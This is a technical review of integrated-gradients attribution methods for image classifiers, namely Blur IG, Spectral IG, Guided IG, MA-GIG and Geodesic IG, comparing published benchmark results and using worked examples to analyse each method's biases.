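On the 9,684 ImageNet photographs with human annotations, Blur IG scored an AUC of 0.738, an F1 of 0.693 and an error of 0.209. XRAI was far ahead with an AUC of 0.836, and Grad-CAM was slightly ahead with 0.742. Blur IG beat every version of IG, though its AUC was only 0.009 above that of IG with black and white baselines.

Xu and colleagues also scored the methods on the 141 retinal photographs.

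| Method | AUC | F1 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur IG | 0.831 | 0.293 | 0.061 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.828 | 0.307 | 0.062 |
| IG, four random baselines | 0.827 | 0.344 | 0.060 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.818 | 0.296 | 0.062 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.817 | 0.249 | 0.058 |
| XRAI | 0.805 | 0.285 | 0.068 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that Blur IG does better on this task, but it leads only on AUC, by 0.003 over plain IG. It comes fourth on F1 and third on error. With only 141 images and no error margins, the top four methods are hard to tell apart by AUC, which is also a lenient measure for lesions this small. IG with random baselines has a clear lead on F1, even though Xu and colleagues criticise this version for adding features.

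Two retinal photographs in the paper illustrate the case for Blur IG better than the averages do. In the first, IG with a noise baseline marked a bright spot on the optic disc that was a camera artifact, while Blur IG marked the lesions and not the artifact. In the second, both methods marked the abnormal new blood vessels critical to the diagnosis, but IG again marked many spots with no apparent clinical meaning. Grad-CAM gave the area with the vessels only negative attributions.

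For one everyday photograph, Xu and colleagues checked the map against the network's behaviour. The network correctly classified a container as "eggnog". Blur IG marked the packaging label, while the other two methods marked the top of the container. They found that the network classified containers of similar shape and colour without the packaging label as "water jug", so the label seems to have been decisive. This is stronger evidence than overlap with a human outline, but it comes from a single picture.

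### A bias towards shape

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that each path has its own bias. In a photograph of a baboon, IG with a black baseline emphasised the light areas. When the baseline was a grey-scale copy of the photograph, IG emphasised the pink face and rump, because only the colour changed along the path. Blur IG emphasised the outline of the body, especially the head and limbs.

This follows from the diffusion equation. The Laplacian is zero inside an evenly coloured area, so the pixels there do not change until the blur is wide enough to mix in colours from outside. At the centre of a disc with a radius of 50 pixels, even a blur with σ = 17 takes only about 1 percent of its weight from beyond the edge. At that level of blur, the network may not recognise anything in the picture. The centre of the disc hardly changes while the score rises, so it gets almost no attribution, however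 large its gradients are. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a similar bias for IG with a blurred baseline, where pixels that resemble their neighbours may get less importance.

Another reason Blur IG understates the role of colour is that blurring preserves a photograph's overall colour. A blurred copy of a mostly green photograph is still mostly green. Any part of the score that comes from the overall colour is already present at the start of the path, so Blur IG assigns it to no pixel. Because the method tends to produce maps that trace outlines anyway, such a map is weak evidence that the network relies on shape.

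### Spectral Integrated Gradients

Kim and colleagues' main objection to Blur IG is this bias. They plotted the attribution at successive points on the path for several photographs, including one of a water tower, and found that Blur IG concentrated on high-contrast edges along the silhouette. Their alternative, Spectral Integrated Gradients (Spectral IG), also goes from coarse to fine, but it starts from a black image and adds the photograph in layers instead of blurring it.

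The layers come from the singular value decomposition, which writes any grid of numbers as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is one column of values multiplied by one row of values. For a photograph x and a baseline x′,

$$x - x' = \sum_i d_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad d_1 \ge d_2 \ge \dots \ge 0 ,$$

where u_i is the column, v_i the row and d_i the strength of the pattern. Keeping only the first k patterns gives the closest possible approximation, in squared error, that uses k patterns. In natural photographs the strong patterns tend to hold large structures, and the weak ones fine texture and noise.

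Spectral IG brings in the strong patterns first and lets them overlap. With t running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph, and an overlap parameter ω, pattern i starts to appear at

$$t_i = (1-\omega)\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{d_1}\right)$$

and grows evenly until it is complete at t_i + ω. Kim and colleagues use ω = 0.4. The strongest pattern then grows from t = 0 to 0.4, and a pattern half as strong from 0.3 to 0.7. At ω = 1 all patterns grow together, which is the straight path of IG.

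Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition sorts patterns by strength, and that strength only happens to go with coarseness in natural images. Fine vertical stripes that run from top to bottom are a counterexample, since they form a single strong pattern and would appear at once. The method also gives up the property for which Xu and colleagues chose blurring. Take a picture of four pixels, three white and one black:

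$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

At t = 0.4, the pixel that is black in the sharp image has a brightness of 0.41, and the white pixel diagonally opposite has reached 1.16, which is brighter than white. How much this matters in a real photograph, with hundreds of patterns, is an open question.

Spectral IG still did better than Blur IG on most tests. The table gives DiffID scores, where higher is better, for three classifiers on pictures of pets, flowers and ImageNet objects.

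| Pictures | Classifier | IG | Blur IG | Spectral IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | ResNet18 | 0.379 | 0.546 | 0.521 |
| Pets | VGG16 | 0.526 | 0.625 | 0.653 |
| Pets | InceptionV3 | 0.344 | 0.525 | 0.533 |
| Flowers | ResNet18 | 0.177 | 0.263 | 0.253 |
| Flowers | VGG16 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 0.322 |
| Flowers | InceptionV3 | 0.255 | 0.256 | 0.282 |
| ImageNet | ResNet18 | 0.159 | 0.312 | 0.342 |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.240 | 0.326 | 0.374 |
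| ImageNet | InceptionV3 | 0.192 | 0.347 | 0.378 |

Spectral IG scores better than Blur IG in seven of the nine comparisons. The averages are 0.288 for IG, 0.390 for Blur IG and 0.407 for Spectral IG, so the gain from IG to Blur IG is about six times the gain from Blur IG to Spectral IG. Spectral IG has the better insertion score in eight of the nine cases, but Blur IG has the better deletion score in six. Kim and colleagues suggest that maps with strong edges do well in tests that remove the most important pixels first.

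Spectral IG also did better than Blur IG on two further tests. On ROAD, a removal test that fills the gaps so that their shape reveals less information, it scored higher on all three ImageNet classifiers, for example 0.267 to 0.252 on ResNet18. In the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-ranked point falls on the object, Spectral IG was right 66.9 percent of the time and Blur IG 64.8 percent.

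Scores were steady when the overlap ω was between 0.3 and 0.5, but on the pet pictures with ResNet18 they fell from 0.518 at 0.5 to 0.363 at 0.6, slightly below plain IG. Kim and colleagues think the path becomes too similar to a straight line, but such a gradual change probably would not cause such a sudden drop.

They also replaced the singular value decomposition with three standard ways of splitting an image into coarse and fine layers, none of which adapts to the photograph. The best of the three averaged 0.351 in that test, compared with 0.405 for Spectral IG. They infer that the gain comes more from adapting to the photograph than from the coarse-to-fine order. Blur IG's average of 0.390 complicates this inference, because Gaussian blur does not adapt to the photograph either, yet its score was close to Spectral IG's.

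The choice of starting image may again partly explain this. On ImageNet with ResNet18, Spectral IG scored 0.345 and plain IG 0.156 when both started from a black image. When both started from a blurred copy of the photograph, they scored 0.314 and 0.304.

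## Guided IG: letting the model's gradients choose the path

Blur IG and Spectral IG follow paths that depend only on the photograph and the starting image, so every classifier gets the same sequence of images. Guided IG uses the classifier's gradients to decide which pixels to change next. It still starts from a baseline, usually black, and ends at the photograph. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov and colleagues present the method as a way to stop irrelevant pixels from building up credit along the path.

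### Large gradients where the score is flat

On the straight line from a black image to a photograph, the score often rises early and then levels off. A flat score would mean a zero gradient if there were only one input, but with many pixels it can also come from large gradients that offset each other. Suppose two pixels each brighten by 0.1 while their gradients are 5 and −5. The score stays the same, but one pixel gets an attribution of +0.5 and the other −0.5.

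Most of this credit would cancel out if the gradients kept changing sign along the line, but if they stay the same over seven such stretches, the two pixels accumulate +3.5 and −3.5. In a photograph of a house finch, Kapishnikov and colleagues found the second pattern: the gradients at different points on the line tended to point in similar directions. In another example, the score hardly changed over the last 70 percent of the line, but the gradients there remained large.

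Kapishnikov and colleagues attribute this to the straight line passing close to images with much higher or lower scores. The gradients must be large where a tiny change to the picture can change the score that much. In the abstract on Google's website, they call these nearby images "adversarial examples", the usual name for pictures altered slightly to mislead a classifier.

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues at Facebook AI had already measured the problem across 2,500 ImageNet images in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020). They split the line at the point where the score had completed 90 percent of its rise, which for the Inception-v3 classifier was on average 28 percent of the way along. By completeness, the attributions from the rest of the line add up to only a tenth of the change in score, but their absolute values added up to about 2.5 times those from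 the first part. The ratio was about 1.8 for two other classifiers.

The two parts of the line also produced different maps. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern, was 0.26 for Inception-v3. The full IG map was more similar to the late part's map (0.88) than to the early part's (0.63). In a test that removes pixels in order of attribution, where a higher score means a map is more faithful to the network, the early part scored 0.284, the full map 0.249 and the late part 0.157. This is good evidence that the flat stretch makes IG maps worse.

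How much worse may depend on which output the map explains. Miglani and colleagues used the logit, the raw score before the softmax function turns it into a probability p. Softmax multiplies the logit's gradient by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. If the map explains the probability instead, a confident prediction can therefore shrink the gradients near the end of the line. This could be why Sturmfels and colleagues saw large gradients mainly at the start.

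A simpler remedy is to keep the straight path and discount the part where the model's score is nearly flat. Miglani and colleagues proposed using only the early part of the path, and *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) concentrates on the part where the score changes quickly. Kapishnikov and colleagues cite the first method but don't compare Guided IG with it, so their results can't show that changing the path works better than shortening it.

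### A path that depends on the model

An adaptive path method is a path method whose route can depend on the model as well as on the baseline and the input. Once the route is fixed, it shares out credit by the usual formula, so completeness still holds. (Kapishnikov and colleagues also claim that Guided IG preserves symmetry, which Sarpong and Commey dispute.)

To decide which route is best, Kapishnikov and colleagues define a quantity they call noise. With g_i(t) for the gradient of feature i and v_i(t) for its rate of change along the path, it is

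$$\ell_{\text{noise}} = \sum_i \int_0^1 \big|\,g_i(t)\,v_i(t)\,\big|\,dt .$$

In the example with gradients of 5 and −5, each stretch adds 1 to the noise and nothing to the score. The noise is always at least the absolute change in score from baseline to input. The two are equal if no feature moves the score in the opposite direction to the overall change.

Finding the path with the least noise would require knowing how the network responds to every possible image. Guided IG therefore takes a greedy approach. At each step it chooses the move that adds the least noise, without considering how much noise later moves will add.

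Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, optimise a related quantity over whole paths. Their method took about 840 seconds per photograph, compared with 5 for Guided IG, which chooses its path greedily, and 1 for IG. They state a theorem that on an ideal path the sum of the absolute attributions equals the absolute change in score, which would mean that no feature's attribution cancels another's.

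The theorem can't hold for every model, because features can really push the score in opposite directions. For example, if F = x₁ − 0.5x₂ and both features go from 0 to 1, every path gives attributions of 1 and −0.5. Their absolute values add up to 1.5, although the score rises by only 0.5. Similarly, a dog in an image can count against the label "cat". The noise measure doesn't distinguish such evidence from spurious credit, so a lower value doesn't always mean a better explanation.

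### The algorithm

The user chooses the number of steps, T, and the share of pixels to move at a time. Kapishnikov and colleagues used 200 steps and a share of 10 percent. In a colour image, each colour value counts separately, but "pixel" is accurate enough here.

1. Compute the gradient of the score for every pixel at the current image.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final values, select the 10 percent with the smallest absolute gradients.
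3. Move the selected pixels towards their values in the photograph and leave the others alone. Together, the moves must cover 1/T of the total distance from baseline to photograph, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all pixels.
4. Add each selected pixel's gradient times its movement to its attribution.
5. Repeat from the first step until the image matches the photograph.

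Suppose 1,000 pixels must each rise from 0 to 1. The total distance is 1,000, so each of the 200 steps covers 5. The first step selects 100 pixels and moves each by 0.05. If the selected pixels reach their final values before the step has covered its distance, the algorithm selects more pixels using the same gradients.

Every step covers the same distance, so moving the pixels with the smallest gradients adds the least noise at that step. Once a pixel reaches its final value, it receives no more attribution, however large its gradient becomes later. A background pixel that moves to its final value while its gradient is close to zero therefore can't accumulate spurious attribution afterwards. Guided IG moves the pixels with large gradients later, when their gradients may have shrunk.

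Sarpong and Commey say that Guided IG's path avoids low-gradient regions, but the method moves low-gradient pixels first. *IG2* (2024), which proposes another path method, describes Guided IG as avoiding the "saturated area". That is closer to the aim, provided that "saturated" means the score is flat, not that the gradients are small.

Guided IG still assigns no attribution to the black beetle's pixels when the baseline is black, because their values don't change along the path. The usual remedy is again to average the attribution maps from a black and a white baseline.

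Guided IG is also slower than IG, even with the same number of steps. IG's images are all known in advance, so a graphics processor can compute many of their gradients at once. In Guided IG, the next image depends on the gradients at the current one, so the steps for one photograph have to run in sequence. The processor can still work on several photographs in parallel.

### Noise removed, or an interaction hidden?

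A model with two features shows what the greedy rule can do to an explanation. Let

$$F = x_1 + 2x_1x_2 ,$$

with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 1), so that the score rises from 0 to 3. The gradient for x₁ is 1 + 2x₂ and the gradient for x₂ is 2x₁.

IG raises both features together. The average gradient is 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so the attributions are (2, 1). Guided IG moves x₂ first because its gradient at the start is 0, while the gradient for x₁ is 1. The gradient for x₂ stays at 0 as long as x₁ is 0, so its attribution is 0. Raising x₂ to 1 increases the gradient for x₁ from 1 to 3 before x₁ moves, so the attributions are (3, 0).

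| Path | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| x₂ first (Guided IG) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| x₁ first | 1 | 2 | 3 |

All three paths have a noise of 3, the lowest possible value, because neither gradient is ever negative. Guided IG therefore removes no noise here. The noise objective does not favor (3, 0), and Guided IG produces that result only because of its greedy rule.

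Guided IG differs from IG in how it treats the term 2x₁x₂, which has an effect only when both features are present. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, analyse attribution methods by how they distribute such interactions. IG splits this interaction equally, giving 1 to each feature, and x₁ also gets 1 for its own term. Guided IG assigns the whole interaction to x₁.

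SAMP, the method by Zhang and colleagues, uses roughly the opposite greedy rule. It first moves the pixel expected to raise the score the most, which here is x₁, so the interaction is attributed to x₂. Zhang and colleagues prefer attributions concentrated on few features, and they measure this by the variance of the attributions. By that measure, Guided IG's (3, 0) is better than the (1, 2) that SAMP's rule produces.

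An attribution of 0 for x₂ is hard to defend, since setting x₂ to zero would lower the score from 3 to 1. It also violates Perturbation-ε, which Kapishnikov's team had used to criticize IG in the XRAI paper. This condition requires x₂'s attribution to be at least some positive fraction of the 2 points lost. IG meets it in this example, with an attribution of 1.

In a photograph, x₁ could be a duck and x₂ the water around it, which the network uses only when it also detects a duck. Guided IG would fill in the water first and give it no credit, then give the duck the entire score. The map would look cleaner than IG's, and its localization score would probably rise, even though removing the water would cut the network's score by two thirds. A map could look the same if Guided IG had removed only noise from it.

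### Anchors

Kapishnikov and colleagues worried that an unrestricted path could stray too far from the straight line and pass through images very unlike the training data. Guided IG's path can also be up to √N times as long as the straight line in Euclidean distance, where N is the number of features, or almost 390 times for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The two paths have the same length if one adds up the absolute changes of all pixels, because no pixel's value ever moves back towards its starting point.

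The noise objective could in principle include a penalty for distance from the straight line. Kapishnikov and colleagues used a simpler substitute, anchors, which are points on the straight line that the path must pass through. With K anchors, they cut the line into K + 1 equal segments, ran Guided IG on each in turn and added up the attributions.

With one anchor, the path in the two-feature example has to pass through (0.5, 0.5). The feature x₂ moves first in both segments. It gets 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second, while x₁ gets 1 and then 1.5. The result is (2.5, 0.5), halfway between Guided IG and IG. For K anchors, the attributions in this example are

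$$\left(2 + \frac{1}{K+1},\; 1 - \frac{1}{K+1}\right).$$

With 20 anchors this is about (2.05, 0.95), so most of the hidden interaction is visible again. The effect could be larger or smaller on a real network. More anchors also bring back some of the straight line's problems, because an anchor can lie where irrelevant pixels have large gradients.

The third-party package *pytorch attribution* limits the path by keeping each pixel within 2 percentage points of its position on the straight line, rather than by using anchors. It also selects 25 percent of the pixels at a time by default, so its maps may not match those made with the Guided IG paper's settings.

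### The closed-path test

Attribution methods are hard to test because nobody knows the correct attributions for a real network. Kapishnikov and colleagues propose defining them as the average of the attributions from all possible paths between two points. When the two points are the same, each path can be reversed to give every pixel the opposite attribution. The average is therefore zero for every pixel, which gives the test a known answer.

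They built loops that go from a photograph to a random point, then to another random point and back to the photograph. They ran each method on each of the three legs and added up the attributions. Any total other than zero counts as an error. The test used 50 loops for each of 200 ImageNet photographs, or 10,000 in all.

| Classifier | IG, mean squared error | Guided IG, mean squared error | Ratio |
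|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 3.82 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2 |
| Inception | 5.94 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.44 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 |
| ResNet | 6.71 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.86 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 |

The differences are large, but the test favours methods with small attributions. Halving every attribution would cut the squared error to a quarter without making the map more accurate. Guided IG is meant to keep absolute attributions small, so it will tend to do well on this test whether or not it assigns credit to the right pixels. Ratios of 3.6 to 5.2 are about what you would expect if its attributions were half the size of IG's. Dividing each method's error by the squared size of its attributions on the separate legs would make the comparison fairer.

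The result also depends on the shape of the loop. On a path that goes out and straight back, IG's error is zero because it follows the same line in both directions. Guided IG can take a different route back. For F = x₁ + 2x₁x₂, its attributions are (3, 0) on the way out and, with very small steps, (−1.25, −1.75) on the way back. The totals are 1.75 and −1.75, where both should be zero. On a triangular loop from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (1, 1) and back, Guided IG has smaller errors than IG, with totals of −0.25 and 0.25 against −1 and 1.

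Another problem for Guided IG is the definition of correct attributions, which applies to ordinary paths as well as loops. For the two-feature model, it gives (2, 1). Every path has a mirror image that swaps the two features' shares of the interaction, so if a path and its mirror image count equally, each feature's average share is 1. By this definition, IG's attributions for the example are exactly right and Guided IG's are wrong.

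### Localization scores

Kapishnikov and colleagues measured localization AUC on about 4,000 annotated ImageNet photographs for each of three classifiers, on 5,000 photographs from Open Images, and on 165 retinal photographs. All methods that need a baseline used a black image. "SmoothGrad on IG" averages IG maps over noisy copies of the photograph.

| Method | ImageNet, MobileNet | ImageNet, Inception | ImageNet, ResNet | Open Images | Retina |
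|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.611 | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Blur IG | 0.652 | 0.662 | 0.663 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| IG | 0.629 | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.705 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.691 | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.776 | 0.761 | 0.755 | 0.474 | 0.837 |
| SmoothGrad on IG | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.781 | 0.662 | 0.637 |
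| XRAI on IG | 0.731 | 0.765 | 0.762 | 0.631 | 0.793 |
| XRAI on Guided IG, no anchors | 0.838 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.718 | 0.630 |
| XRAI on Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.808 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.719 | 0.831 |

Guided IG beats IG and Blur IG on ImageNet with all three classifiers. It doesn't beat Grad-CAM, which scores 0.776 on MobileNet to Guided IG's 0.705. On Open Images, Guided IG scores higher than Grad-CAM, which falls below the 0.5 expected of a random ranking. But Guided IG's 0.630 there is only slightly above the edge detector's 0.606.

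SmoothGrad on IG, an older method for reducing noise, scores higher than Guided IG on all the everyday photographs. SmoothGrad can also be applied to Guided IG, and with 20 anchors this combination scores between 0.767 and 0.799 on ImageNet. But smoothing does badly on the retinal images, where the relevant spots are small.

Guided IG without anchors also fails on the retinal images. Its AUC of 0.619 is below the edge detector's and far below IG's 0.833. The AUC rises to 0.863 with 20 anchors and to 0.865 with 40, the best result on this set. One possible reason is that the gradients at a black image are a poor guide to which pixels will matter later. A lesion pixel that moves too early gets hardly any credit and cannot gain more later. With anchors, every pixel has to move again in each segment, so a poor choice in one segment does less harm.

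XRAI on Guided IG has the best ImageNet scores in the table, but the black baseline exaggerates the benefit of Guided IG. On ImageNet with the Inception classifier, the gap narrows with XRAI's usual black and white baselines and disappears with two random ones:

| Baseline | XRAI on IG | XRAI on Guided IG, no anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.765 | 0.829 |
| Black and white | 0.820 | 0.854 |
| Two random images | 0.843 | 0.843 |

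The same happens without XRAI. Guided IG with 20 anchors and two random baselines scores 0.617 on Open Images and 0.792 on the retinal images. Blur IG, which needs no baseline image, scores 0.619 and 0.830.

### SIC scores, and what anchors do to them

Localization scores can't show whether Guided IG removes noise or hides context, since both would move credit onto the object. The softmax information curve (SIC) is more relevant because it measures how the network responds as the top-ranked pixels become sharp. For this test, Kapishnikov and colleagues used black and white baselines.

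| Method | ImageNet, MobileNet | ImageNet, Inception | ImageNet, ResNet | Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.402 | 0.499 | 0.544 | 0.694 |
| Blur IG | 0.411 | 0.501 | 0.560 | 0.659 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.423 | 0.516 | 0.550 | 0.634 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.453 | 0.546 | 0.584 | 0.701 |
| Guided IG, 40 anchors | 0.453 | 0.551 | 0.592 | 0.734 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.691 | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.662 |
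| XRAI on IG | 0.671 | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.843 |
| XRAI on Guided IG, 40 anchors | 0.692 | 0.752 | 0.771 | 0.866 |

Without anchors, Guided IG scores only slightly better than IG on ImageNet, and well below both IG and Blur IG on Open Images. Anchors improve its score on every classifier. Guided IG without anchors is better only for localization, though Kapishnikov and colleagues conclude that it seems the better choice for natural images.

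The two measures move in opposite directions on ImageNet. For the Inception classifier with black and white baselines, going from no anchors to 40 lowers the localization AUC from 0.738 to 0.706 and raises the SIC from 0.516 to 0.551. One would expect this if the unrestricted path moved credit onto the object but made the attributions somewhat less faithful. SIC has its own biases, so the pattern is only a hint, but it is a good reason to use anchors even on everyday photographs.

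XRAI on Guided IG has the highest scores in the table, though it beats Grad-CAM on ImageNet by only 0.001 to 0.013. Replacing IG with Guided IG inside XRAI raises the score by about 0.02, much less than adding XRAI to IG does on the same classifiers.

### Better "in nearly every experiment"?

Kapishnikov and colleagues write that Guided IG "outperforms other, related methods in nearly every experiment". Their two tables compare it with each other method nine times, five by localization AUC and four by SIC.

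| Rival | Wins for Guided IG without anchors | Wins for Guided IG with 20 anchors |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Blur IG | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| XRAI on IG | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The claim is accurate if "related methods" means other path methods that score single pixels, and if Guided IG uses 20 anchors. Kapishnikov and colleagues recommended that number after seeing these results, so a fair test of it would need new images. Guided IG on its own usually performs worse than Grad-CAM and XRAI.

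An outside test did not reproduce even Guided IG's advantage over IG. Salek and Enguehard hid the highest-ranked pixels in 100 Pascal VOC photographs and measured how far the probability of the correct label fell. Guided IG scored 0.20, IG 0.21 and a random ranking 0.16 (higher is better). With only 100 images, the difference between Guided IG and IG is too small to mean much.

The gap was wider on an artificial task with only two features, in which a small network learns to separate two crescents of points. Salek and Enguehard checked whether the points with the largest total attributions belonged to the class the network was meant to detect. Guided IG scored 0.361, closer to the random ranking's 0.299 than to IG's 0.487. With two features, the greedy rule has very few routes to choose from, so the result is weak evidence about photographs. It still shows that following the smallest gradients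 can make an explanation worse.

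## Keeping the guided path close to real images

Guided IG moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first, so partway along its path one background pixel may have its final brightness while its neighbour is still black. Photographs don't look like this, so the gradients of a classifier trained on photographs may mean little at such images. Guided IG relies on those gradients both to compute each pixel's attribution and to choose which pixels to move next.

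Kapishnikov and colleagues saw this risk and added anchors, which pull the path back to the straight line. In *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) object that anchors bring back the path that Guided IG was meant to avoid. Their method, Manifold-Aligned Guided IG (MA-GIG), keeps the guided selection but tries to make the intermediate images more realistic.

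### A surface of plausible images

Most possible grids of pixel values look like static. Photographs are rare among them, and thousands of their pixels change together when a cloud passes or the camera moves. The manifold hypothesis is that realistic images lie on or near a thin, smooth surface, called the data manifold, inside the space of all possible images.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the realistic images are the points on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Starting from (0.6, 0.8), raising only the first pixel by 0.1 gives (0.7, 0.8), which is 0.063 outside the circle. A step of the same length along the circle's tangent gives (0.68, 0.74), which is only 0.005 outside. If each point on the circle is instead described by its angle, changing the angle changes both pixels at once and never leaves the circle.

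Kim and colleagues prove that a Guided IG step leaves the manifold of realistic images if the step's component perpendicular to it is large enough relative to its curvature. The proof covers one step from a realistic image, but Guided IG usually starts from a black one. They also say that these errors accumulate along the path, but their formula gives only an upper limit on the distance from the manifold, so it doesn't show that the path strays far.

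Staying on the manifold would not remove all spurious credit either. Suppose the gradient at (0.6, 0.8) is (3, 4), which points straight away from the circle. The tangent step changes the pixels by 0.08 and −0.06, so they receive +0.24 and −0.24, which cancel out. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, found that a network can perform well on new images without having gradients that point along the manifold. They propose that the attributions themselves must align with the manifold, and computing gradients at realistic images does not guarantee that.

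### Guided selection in a latent space

MA-GIG uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model made of two networks. The encoder turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, its latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Each latent number is like the angle in the circle example, because changing it alters many pixels together.

With a black baseline, the method works as follows:

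1. Encode the black image and the photograph. The path starts at the black image's code.
2. Decode the current code into an image and run the classifier on it.
3. Compute how fast the score changes with each latent number. If D_i is the decoder's value for pixel i and z_j is a latent number, this is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j} = \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial D_i}{\partial z_j} .$$

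4. Select the 5 percent of latent numbers with the smallest absolute gradients, and move them part of the way towards their values in the photograph's code.
5. Repeat from the second step. Kim and colleagues use 200 steps in all.
6. Put the true black image and the true photograph at the two ends of the path, because the decoder does not rebuild them perfectly. Then give each pixel its gradient times its change, summed over the steps.

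The result is an ordinary map of pixels, although the selection took place among latent numbers.

Guided IG stops selecting pixels once they reach their final values, but MA-GIG's algorithm, as printed, selects from all the latent numbers at every step. Numbers whose gradients stay large may therefore not move until the last step, which sets the whole code to the photograph's code at once. Much of the attribution could then come from that one step. Kim and colleagues do observe that the attribution arises mainly near the end of the path, which they consider an advantage because the object is fully formed by then.

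### Results against the other paths

Kim and colleagues ran tests on 370 pet images, 500 flower images and 500 ImageNet images, each with three classifiers. The table shows DiffID scores (insertion minus deletion, higher is better) averaged over the classifiers.

| Method | Pets | Flowers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.416 | 0.250 | 0.195 |
| Enhanced IG, straight line between latent codes | 0.395 | 0.243 | 0.190 |
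| Manifold IG, curved path between latent codes | 0.384 | 0.240 | 0.177 |
| Guided IG | 0.426 | 0.233 | 0.272 |
| IG² | 0.472 | 0.108 | 0.248 |
| MA-GIG | 0.495 | 0.299 | 0.308 |

MA-GIG beat IG and Guided IG with every classifier on every data set. On a larger set of 5,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, it scored only slightly higher than Guided IG (0.267 to 0.253), and Guided IG had the better deletion score. The settings listed for Guided IG include no anchors, so the comparison probably used its weaker version.

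The results in the second and third rows are evidence against the off-manifold explanation. Both methods move through the latent space of a VAE without guided selection, and they scored below plain IG in 17 of 18 comparisons. If unrealistic images were the main source of bad attributions, these paths should have helped. The gain seems to require both guided selection and the latent space, and the experiments don't show why.

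Kim and colleagues did not include Blur IG, so their results can't show whether MA-GIG improves on it.

The choice of VAE also affects the result. On ImageNet with ResNet18, MA-GIG scored between 0.236 and 0.271 with four different VAEs, and with two of them it scored below Guided IG's 0.254. The best of the four was trained on ImageNet. Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a VAE will work well. Across all the tests, the correlation between reconstruction error and DiffID was +0.41, so the less accurate VAEs did somewhat better, if anything.

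### Are the decoded images more realistic?

Kim and colleagues used LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to people, to compare each image on the path with the photograph being explained. On ImageNet, the average distance over the path was 0.665 for Guided IG and 0.475 for MA-GIG. This shows that the images on MA-GIG's path look more like that photograph, which doesn't necessarily mean they look more like real photographs in general.

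A more direct test used the classifier's internal features to compare the images with real ones. About 57 percent of MA-GIG's images fell within the range of the real ones, against 40 percent for Guided IG. Another measure of distance from real images barely changed, from 29.93 to 29.84. MA-GIG's path is probably more realistic, but much of it still lies outside the range of real images.

The classifier's predictions are less encouraging. ResNet18 gave the correct label an average probability of 0.051 along the MA-GIG path and 0.027 along the Guided IG path, so it hardly recognised the object for most of either path. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some decoded images contain artifacts.

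A VAE also learns only an approximation of the data manifold. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026), which builds attribution paths with another kind of generative model, notes that proving a path stays on the true manifold would require a definition of that manifold and a test of whether an image belongs to it.

### Geodesic IG: searching for the whole path

A geodesic is the shortest path between two points under some measure of length. For Geodesic IG, Salek and Enguehard use a measure that depends on the classifier, aiming to avoid regions with large gradients. The measure does not take into account whether the images along the path are realistic.

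The two-crescent "half-moons" task, on which Guided IG did badly, illustrates the problem. The trained network's score is almost flat inside each crescent and changes steeply at the boundary. The straight line from the baseline at (−0.5, −0.5) runs mostly through the steep region for some points and crosses it quickly for others. Points in the first group can get attributions such as +3 and −2, and points in the second +0.5 and +0.5. Both pairs add up to 1, as completeness requires, but the first suggests that the features conflict, which the nearly flat score inside the crescents gives no reason to expect.

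In theory, Geodesic IG measures a path γ by how much the score changes along it:

$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{d}{dt}F(\gamma(t))\right|dt .$$

This does not single out one path. Every path along which the score never falls has the same length, equal to the total rise in the score. Salek and Enguehard accept that the shortest path is not unique where the score is flat, but many paths also tie for shortest where it is not flat.

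Their algorithms use a different measure, which does favour particular paths. For the half-moons, they connect each of 10,000 sample points to its 15 nearest neighbours. Each link's weight is its length times the average size of the gradient along it, and a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the chain from baseline to input with the lowest total weight.

The model F = x₁ + 2x₁x₂, used earlier to show how Guided IG can hide an interaction, makes the difference clear:

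| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Attributions | Total change in score | Length weighted by gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | (2, 1) | 3 | 3.19 |
| x₁ first | (1, 2) | 3 | 4.34 |
| x₂ first (Guided IG) | (3, 0) | 3 | 5.21 |

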